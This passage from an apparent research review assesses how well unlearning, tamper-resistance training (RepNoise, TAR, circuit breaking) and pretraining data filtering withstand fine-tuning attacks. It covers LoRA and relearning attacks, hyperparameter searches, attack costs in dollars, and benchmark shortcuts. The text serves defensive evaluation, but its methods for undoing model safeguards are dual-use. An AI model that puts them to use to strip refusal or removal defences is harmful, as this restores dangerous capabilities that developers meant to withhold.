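The TAR models lost about ten points on MMLU, the measure of general ability that TAR's designers had used, and could solve almost none of the GSM8K problems. GSM8K scores probably fell further because MMLU answers are single letters while the mathematics problems need several sentences of working, and a model that can't write coherently may still pick the right letter. The last row shows that the TAR models complied with more harmful requests than the original did, which is odd for a safety method. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had partly overwritten the earlier refusal training.

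### Why the original tests missed so much

TAR had been tested more thoroughly than most methods, but many of the 28 attacks used to test it were similar. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings. Only two used LoRA, and the main table reported an average over all 28. If 26 attacks had left the score at 25% and the two LoRA attacks had restored it to 70%, the average would have been about 28%. That would look like near-complete protection, even though an attacker could reach 70% by using LoRA.

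The tests had also influenced the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their list after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. One such attack combined fine-tuning on harmless and hazardous text. When they included a version of it in TAR's training, the average biology score after two test attacks of this type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This supports their claim that a developer can patch known weaknesses, but a model's resistance to an attack it has been patched against is a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

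### Searching for the best attack

*TamperBench* replaces the fixed list of attacks with a search. It applied nine kinds of attack to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For every combination of model and attack, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings, or 7,560 trials in total. It kept the most harmful result from the trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10%.

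The search produced a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 for all 21 models, on the StrongREJECT scale of 0 to 1. Five of these models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave no sign that larger models are more resistant.

The 10% limit keeps the results realistic. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model would agree to help with almost anything but be of little use.

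TAR did slightly better than the other four defences, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised TAR's score to 24%. The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's starting point, so TAR's attackers started with a model that had already lost much of its ability.

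These scores measure refusal. A high score means the model gives detailed, convincing answers to harmful requests, not that it has regained knowledge that someone tried to remove. RepNoise was not among the defences tested, and TAR's designers had claimed only a small benefit for refusals. After their own attacks, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. *TamperBench* is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer can remove a capability. It is mainly relevant for its method, because a tester could run the same kind of search against an unlearned model and score that model on WMDP.

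### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

RepNoise and TAR fit a wider pattern that Casper and colleagues describe, in which designers often report resistance to tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result in outside tests is resistance to several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues add that methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning usually remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Models pretrained on filtered data have resisted fine-tuning for longer, but filtering is a different kind of defence.

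*TamperBench* cites the comparison as if both figures were in steps, but one is in examples, and each step processes a batch of examples. With a batch size of 64, which is common in the TAR tests, 10,000 examples take about 156 steps and 50,000 take about 780. Some defences reported to survive tens of thousands of examples may therefore have survived only the several hundred steps that outsiders found.

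TAR fell short of its designers' own claim, which they stated as a number of fine-tuning steps. They first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but outsiders broke the defence within 1,000. The revised paper lowers the figure to 500, and even that doesn't hold against LoRA.

### Does a breakable defence still help?

Defenders can reasonably reply that making attacks more expensive may discourage some attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that tamper resistance raises the initial cost for attackers but that they can eventually get around it, so developers should treat it as a supplement to other measures. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still raise costs in some cases.

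Some evidence supports this reply. *TamperBench* also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and tuning a version of TAR reduced that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Neither defence helped much against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, where every score was at least 0.82. Defences like these could still protect someone who fine-tunes a model on a large dataset without noticing a few harmful examples in it.

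The reply is less convincing when applied to deliberate attackers, because the extra cost is so small. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence forces an attacker to repeat such a run five times, the attacker still spends only a few hundred dollars.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. A defence that forced attackers to collect specialised hazardous texts would make attacks harder. TAR doesn't seem to do this, since the harmless biology text was enough to restore most of the lost score.

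A modest defence is most likely to be useful against accidental damage, but the results here are mixed too. Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise limited the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples could largely restore the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. However, an ordinary user might never train on examples like theirs, because one set gave the model a new persona and the other came from research into which harmless examples do the most damage.

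The TAR paper tested an everyday use by fine-tuning its biology model on economics texts. The model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a gentle test, because the learning rate was a tenth of the one used in many of the paper's attacks. A biology laboratory that fine-tuned the model on its own papers might get a very different result, although few laboratories would choose this model, because it answers basic biology questions with nonsense.

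## How much fine-tuning does leaving data out of pretraining withstand?

Unlearning, RepNoise and TAR start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. If that material is filtered out of the pretraining data instead, the attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model the subject, which should take more data and compute.

### Reviving knowledge and teaching it

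Fine-tuning on ten texts was enough to undo most of RMU's effect, apparently because the answers were still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' (2023) explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities and rarely changes them. Removing a wrapper takes little training and exposes all the capabilities under it at once.

If facts are left out of pretraining and the remaining data doesn't reveal them, the model's weights contain no information about them, which meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Fine-tuning on unrelated facts then can't recover them, so the attacker has to supply each missing fact. In practice, leaving data out gives less of an advantage, because filters miss some documents and a model can infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

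When a filtered model improves after training on the removed papers, it has probably just learned their content, as any model would, so the useful result is how much training it took.

### Pretraining without the documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program searched the pretraining data for them. The filter kept about 92% of the documents without further checks because they contained too few of these terms. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then identified which of the rest were about the unwanted topics. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

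Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on a last phase of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every suspicious document, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the last phase. The weak filter did the same to the web text but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed only 5% of documents. The reference was an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until their models could reach 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so these were not strong models for their size.

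They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name Representation Rerouting. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to push a model's activations on hazardous text in directions unrelated to their original directions, while keeping its activations on harmless text the same. A variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

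Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. O'Brien and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions that models could answer through shortcuts, and circuit breaking did slightly better on the rest. Filtering did slightly better on a cloze test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that test. Neither approach harmed general knowledge much.

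The fine-tuning attacks trained on the biology forget set, the most useful text an attacker could have. Each attack went through it twice, in about 10,000 steps of 16 passages, totalling 305 million tokens. Two runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and outperformed the post-training defences by more than a factor of ten.

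Their harmless fine-tuning test is better evidence that the knowledge was absent. They trained the same models on Wikipedia articles from WikiText, with the same settings. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change. General encyclopedia articles teach a model little specialised biology, so the circuit-broken model must have recovered knowledge it already had, and the filtered models apparently had none to recover.

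One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered other questions. This raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. The researchers suspect the changes taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this attack better, and also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples.

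The results of the long attacks may understate what an attacker could do, because O'Brien and colleagues used only one learning rate and report the average of the four runs, not the best. They did check whether mixing in Wikipedia text made the attack stronger, and it didn't.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

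### Answers supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use its general language skills to find an answer in a passage from a paper removed from its pretraining data, if someone puts that passage in the prompt. A search tool could fetch such passages automatically.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each written by a language model from the abstract of a different paper in the forget set. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

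Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes text on the topic, wherever the text comes from. A filtered model with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and filtering does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

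They point out that this may not help an attacker much, since someone who can find the right document can also read it. The objection is strong when one abstract answers the question. It is weaker when the model has to combine many technical papers or explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone, and the open-book test didn't cover such tasks. The result still shows a limit of filtering, which can keep facts out of the weights but doesn't stop a model from using facts the attacker supplies.

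### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents must either discard a useful article because of one bad paragraph or keep the bad paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

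Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens in pretraining data, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With loss masking, the model could read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal. It needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the largest model trained with document filtering.

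The 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned before any attack, not how well it resists tampering. The effects under attack were much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's, using whichever learning rate got there in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal.

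The figure of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The two tests used different models, unlearning methods, topics and measures of success. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up without learning many facts. Rathi and Radford also counted the tokens needed for complete recovery, but the RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker who would settle for most of the knowledge could therefore find RMU much easier to undo than the factor of 1.5 suggests.

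Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

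### Removable modules and distillation

A developer who filters data must pretrain again for every version of a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces several versions from one training run. Each layer has a large core block and a small extra block for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, always updates the virology block but only sometimes updates the core. The developer can delete the virology block before publishing the weights.

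They measure the result with a compute ratio. If a model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training, the ratio is 0.6. A low ratio on the removed subject means the model knows little about it. Their most detailed published figures come from models with about 26 million parameters trained on children's stories. Four story topics stood in for dangerous subjects. To attack each model, they fine-tuned it for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

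| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics, before attack | Removed topics, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate LoRA adapter for each topic | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores on removed topics start high because children's stories use similar language whatever their topic. Even so, the attack almost completely undid MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. GRAM did about as well as filtering. The adapters look best on the removed topics, but the models with adapters were also weaker on everything else.

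For models of up to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues used four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The attacker had 512 passages on each removed subject, about half a million tokens, and could train on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues kept the best result from each run. At 800 million parameters, the attack again undid most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

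Resistance also grew with model size, but the design of the test explains part of this. The attacker's half million tokens stayed the same while the training data grew. Those tokens equalled about 22% of the original training text on a subject for the smallest model, which had 50 million parameters, and about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they assumed a limited adversary and would expect partial recovery, even from filtered models, with substantially more data or compute. *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 300 times as much distinct text.

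GRAM also isn't equivalent to never learning the sensitive text, because some updates from that text reach the core. In the story experiments, the compute ratio after the attack rose from 0.78 when none of these updates reached the core to 0.97 when all did. GRAM's main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. With only half the data labelled, the ratio on removed subjects before any attack was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a block has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

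*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that already has the knowledge. The developer applies unlearning and then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model doesn't copy the weights, so knowledge that remains in them but doesn't appear in the outputs should mostly not transfer. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*.

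### Recovering protein models for less than 80 dollars

Developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have relied on filtering more than most developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering to justify publishing their weights. In earlier work, researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data, and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but nobody knew how well the model would have performed without the filtering.

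Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of them from AISI, trained the missing comparison models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They pretrained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They left virus proteins out of the data for some models and kept them for others. The broadest filter removed virus proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences in total.

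Filtering lowered larger models' scores on virus proteins more than smaller models'. One test compares a model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the virus data lowered the average correlation on virus proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The largest model scored 0.196 higher on virus proteins than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 in both cases. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, as did Roland and colleagues.

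Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute needed for recovery from the broadest filter, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and its approximate price. The ranges reflect the gaps between checkpoints. The sequence-prediction figures at the two middle sizes are for the group of virus proteins that recovered most slowly.

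| Parameters | Predicting hidden parts of sequences | Price | Predicting effects of mutations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The models got slightly worse at predicting other proteins during recovery, but the decline was less than a tenth of the improvement on virus proteins.

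Harmless fine-tuning had a less clear effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins, its mutation score on virus proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so some of the gain must have come from getting better at the task in general. A tester who hadn't also fine-tuned the unfiltered model might have concluded that harmless data had undone most of the filtering.

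Scale, an AI company that worked on a separate study of biological models, warns that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. This could happen if a model can infer some of the missing material from related sequences. In the protein study, though, narrower filters mostly harmed performance only on the families of virus proteins they left out, so the models didn't readily infer one family from another.

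Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, used a single architecture, and tested only full fine-tuning, so they may have missed attacks that need less compute. Their scores measure how well a model predicts proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to infer from such scores how dangerous a model is.

The protein study's results disagree with Rathi and Radford's on how resistance changes with model size. In the protein study, larger models needed fine-tuning equal to a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. Much of the conflict may come from measuring recovery as a share of pretraining. All the protein models trained on the same number of tokens, so a larger share also means more tokens. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more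 data, with the largest getting roughly 30 times as much as the smallest, so the share could fall even while the number of tokens needed for recovery rose.

### From steps to dollars

To convert a fine-tuning attack into money, Maiwald and colleagues first estimate the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

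They add a smaller term for the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a sequence to one another. They then assume that an H100 processor reaches 34% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. The most expensive recovery needed at most 24 exaFLOPs:

24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours, or about $79.

The cost estimate for *Deep Ignorance* is based on the reported running time of about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Assuming this is the total for all four fine-tuning runs, they took 34 processor-hours, or 8.5 per run. Full fine-tuning takes longer than LoRA, so the estimate for one full run is about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

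O'Brien and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether the 17 hours covered all four runs or each of them. If each run took 17 hours, one attack would cost about $170. The formula supports the lower figure, because 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million is about 13 exaFLOPs, which takes roughly 10 hours at the speed assumed above.

"Ten thousand steps" and "under 100 dollars" describe the same attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the pretraining it was meant to undo. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, which failed within dozens or hundreds, and step counts are a fair way to compare defences under similar attacks. But the price seems trivial next to what an attacker can afford. Filtering can be far more durable than unlearning and still cost very little to attack.

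Steps are also a poor unit for comparing studies. Each step in the protein study processed 262,144 tokens, about eight times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, so the protein attacks processed over four times as many tokens in half as many steps.

The attack cost $50 to run, but that may not have been enough for it to succeed. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps, which would mean $50 was enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, which would mean the test stopped there and complete recovery might cost more. Even ten attempts would cost only about $500.

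The cost of the attack would rise slowly with model size. By the same formula, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens would take about 106 H100-hours and cost about $420. If the model also needed ten times as many tokens, the attack would cost about $4,200. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

All these cost estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing it, which they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The assumption favours the attacker more in *Deep Ignorance*, where the attacker trained on the same collection of papers that the developers had used to build the filter. Someone without that collection would have to find the papers and recognise which ones matter,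 and a calculation based on processor-hours doesn't include that work.

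## How do benchmarks and scoring change the verdict?

Any estimate of how hard it is to undo a filter depends on when the tester counts the capability as recovered. That judgment depends on the questions and how the tester scores the answers, so two people who run the same attack on the same model can reach different verdicts.

### Answering without the knowledge

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can often beat the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, perhaps because it measures length differently, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct.

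Choosing the longest answer beats O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which scored 39.9%, and comes within seven points of their unfiltered one. This shortcut also makes attack results harder to interpret. If fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 46%, the model may have recovered some biology knowledge, or it may have learned to prefer long answers.

A more general check is to hide the question and show a model only the options. O'Brien and colleagues did this with three larger models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). Three models guessing at random would all have been right on about 20. At least one model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out.

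Small models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. The sparse autoencoder study tested Gemma 2B on each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order, which rules out most lucky guesses and any preference for a particular letter. It answered 39 of those correctly in every order even without the question.

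But a model that chooses correctly from the options alone may still have the knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the missing question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if the model also fails to reconstruct the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly argues for reading a model's reasoning before blaming the benchmark.

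Some of the 405 questions seem to require knowledge of biology. Filtering biology documents out of pretraining lowered the score on the 405 by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the other questions. If models answered the 405 only through test-taking tricks, the filter should have made little difference.

### Do shortcuts change the comparison?

O'Brien and colleagues call the other 868 questions the robust subset. As in the correction to Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, subtracting chance from both models' scores before dividing one by the other gives the share of the above-chance score left after filtering. For the strong filter, that share is (39.9 − 25)/(52.8 − 25), or 54%, on all questions and 53% on the robust subset. The last row of the table uses a different scoring method, which the next part explains.

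| Questions | Number | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Share left | Weak filter | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 54% | 41.2% | 58% |
| Shortcut | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 50% | 56.8% | 66% |
| Robust | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 53% | 33.9% | 49% |
| Completion-style | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | none | 26.8% | 16% |

Leaving out the shortcut questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points and the strongly filtered model's by five, but it hardly changes the share. Testers who include these questions and quote only the filtered model's score will overstate its knowledge. They can largely avoid this by comparing the score with an unfiltered model's on the same questions.

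The weak filter is less reassuring. Its share falls from 58% to 49%, moving it from slightly worse than the strong filter to slightly better. The two filters differ by only about seven questions on the robust subset, which is too few to rank them reliably. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different robust scores, 43.0% for the unfiltered model and 35.4% for the strongly filtered one, which would make the strong filter's share 58%.

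### Scoring without the options

Completion-style scoring is the cloze test from *Deep Ignorance*. For each option *a*, the tester calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens after the question *q*:

score(*a*) = (1/|*a*|) × log Pr(*a* | *q*),

where |*a*| is the number of tokens. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The model can't compare the options or spot the odd one out, and dividing by length reduces the effect of longer answers. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that don't work without the options, such as those with "All of the above".

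By this measure the strongly filtered model does no better than chance, although on multiple choice it kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The options may have helped it guess, in which case the multiple-choice score overstates its knowledge. The completion test may also be too hard to detect partial knowledge, since even the unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points. With 1,076 questions, random variation can easily move a score by two or three points, so the strongly filtered model could have kept almost a fifth of that 11-point lead without the test showing it.

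A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed text that looks like exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the unwanted biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

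The two points also indicate how much an attack might add just by teaching the format. These models had already been trained on millions of instruction-following examples, so a model with less of this training could gain more, as Phi-1.5 may have done on TOFU.

### When the model writes its own answer

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions, using both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. A second model judged whether each open-ended answer implied the correct one. Some of the researchers had also developed sharpness-aware unlearning, one of the twelve methods.

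In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the same wrong letter on a multiple-choice question after unlearning with NPO and with RMU, which would count as a success for both methods. When it had to write an answer, it produced nonsense in both cases. Multiple-choice scoring can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the subject from one that can no longer write about it.

The difference between the two methods is clearer in a later test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Lower scores are better in the WMDP rows, and higher scores in the others.

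| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, open-ended | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, written answers) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 14% | 45% |
| WMDP after relearning on forget-set samples | 69% | 79% |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on sentence inference | 70% | 35% |
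| WMDP after fine-tuning on sentiment classification | 53% | 36% |

The two methods perform about equally well on the multiple-choice tests. But the NPO model solved no mathematics problems, so its lower open-ended score on WMDP may only mean that it had trouble writing answers. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports a similar problem with gradient ascent and gradient difference, which produced degenerate text throughout the paper's open-ended tests.

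In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a simple check for this kind of damage. Their NPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions, which is close to chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It also wrote gibberish when given no options.

*BLADE* defends nonsense answers as long as they are confined to the forgotten topics, because an obviously useless answer may be safer than a plausible false one that could mislead a user. This is a reasonable argument about product behavior, but gibberish is weak evidence that the capability was removed, since a model that had never read about the topic would probably give a fluent wrong answer.

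The answer format can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that made a model answer a WMDP question correctly, reasoning that a short text can't supply much information. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, NPO and RMU both made the correct answer slightly harder to elicit than it was from the original model. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made it harder to elicit and NPO made it easier. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format side by side.

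One cause is that developers often do the unlearning in a single format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested the removal of facts about well-known people and found that methods trained on one form of a fact often left other forms largely intact. Anyone who tests only in the format used for unlearning will therefore overestimate how much was removed. The prompt format can also lead to an overestimate, since Qi and colleagues raised the first TAR model's score by putting the questions into its usual chat format.

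### Different attacks and different benchmarks

The last four rows of the Qwen table show that the ranking depends on the fine-tuning data. In-domain relearning trains the model on samples from the forget set, while out-of-domain fine-tuning trains it on an unrelated task. RMU looks much better after out-of-domain fine-tuning and somewhat worse after relearning.

The unrelated tasks give the clearer evidence against NPO. Mathematics problems don't teach biology, and the model's MMLU score shows it could already answer multiple-choice questions, so the rise from 36% to 60% probably came from knowledge still in the weights. RMU's 79% after relearning is harder to interpret because the forget-set samples may have taught the model some of the answers.

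RMU's resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU in a smaller model by fine-tuning it on ten harmless biology texts. A tester who fine-tuned only on mathematics could easily miss this weakness.

Across the twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues found that relearning was generally the stronger attack, and that resistance to jailbreaks correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Methods designed for robustness mostly did better against both kinds of fine-tuning, though adding latent adversarial training to RMU gave no consistent benefit.

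The same attack can look serious on one benchmark and harmless on another. When Fan and colleagues quantized models to 4 bits, NPO's score for forgotten knowledge on MUSE, the news and novels benchmark, rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the NPO model scored 28% both before and after. Someone who tested only on WMDP might conclude that quantization doesn't threaten NPO.

### One answer or many?

Most unlearning tests record one answer per question, produced by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so they sometimes choose less probable tokens and give different answers to the same question. If the right answer appears in 2% of samples, greedy decoding may never show it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

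Reisizadeh and colleagues built a measure of this, leak@*k*, which is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers:

leak@*k* = E[ max(*S*₁, …, *S*_*k*) ],

where *S*_*j* is the score of answer *j*. If each answer is simply right or wrong, this is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers is right. They drew 200 answers to each question. If *c* of them are right, the estimate is

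1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table gives averages for TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and unrestricted sampling. The retrained model never saw the authors that the others were supposed to forget.

| Model | 1 answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
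| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE (Reisizadeh and colleagues' method) | 0.1% | 4.1% |

NPO's score rose from 20.6% for one answer to 74.5% for the best of 128, but the retrained model, which had nothing to leak, still reached 62.2%. A fairer measure is NPO's distance from the retrained model as a share of the distance between the retrained and original models. This share is 31% for one answer and 47% for the best of 128, so sampling does reveal more of the remaining knowledge, though much less than the raw scores imply.

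Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The table doesn't support this for BLUR-NPO, which scored below the retrained model at every number of samples they report.

Many of the retrained model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses. One question in MUSE is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669, and a model retrained without the article containing it gave that answer in one of 64 attempts. The automatic judge may also make mistakes. If it wrongly accepted one answer in 200, a model with no correct answers would still appear to leak on 47% of questions after 128 attempts.

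RULE has the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples answers from the model, finds the ones that reveal the facts, and adds them to the forget set. The resulting model answers far fewer questions correctly than a model that never knew the facts. Like a WMDP score far below 25%, this suggests that the model is avoiding the right answers.

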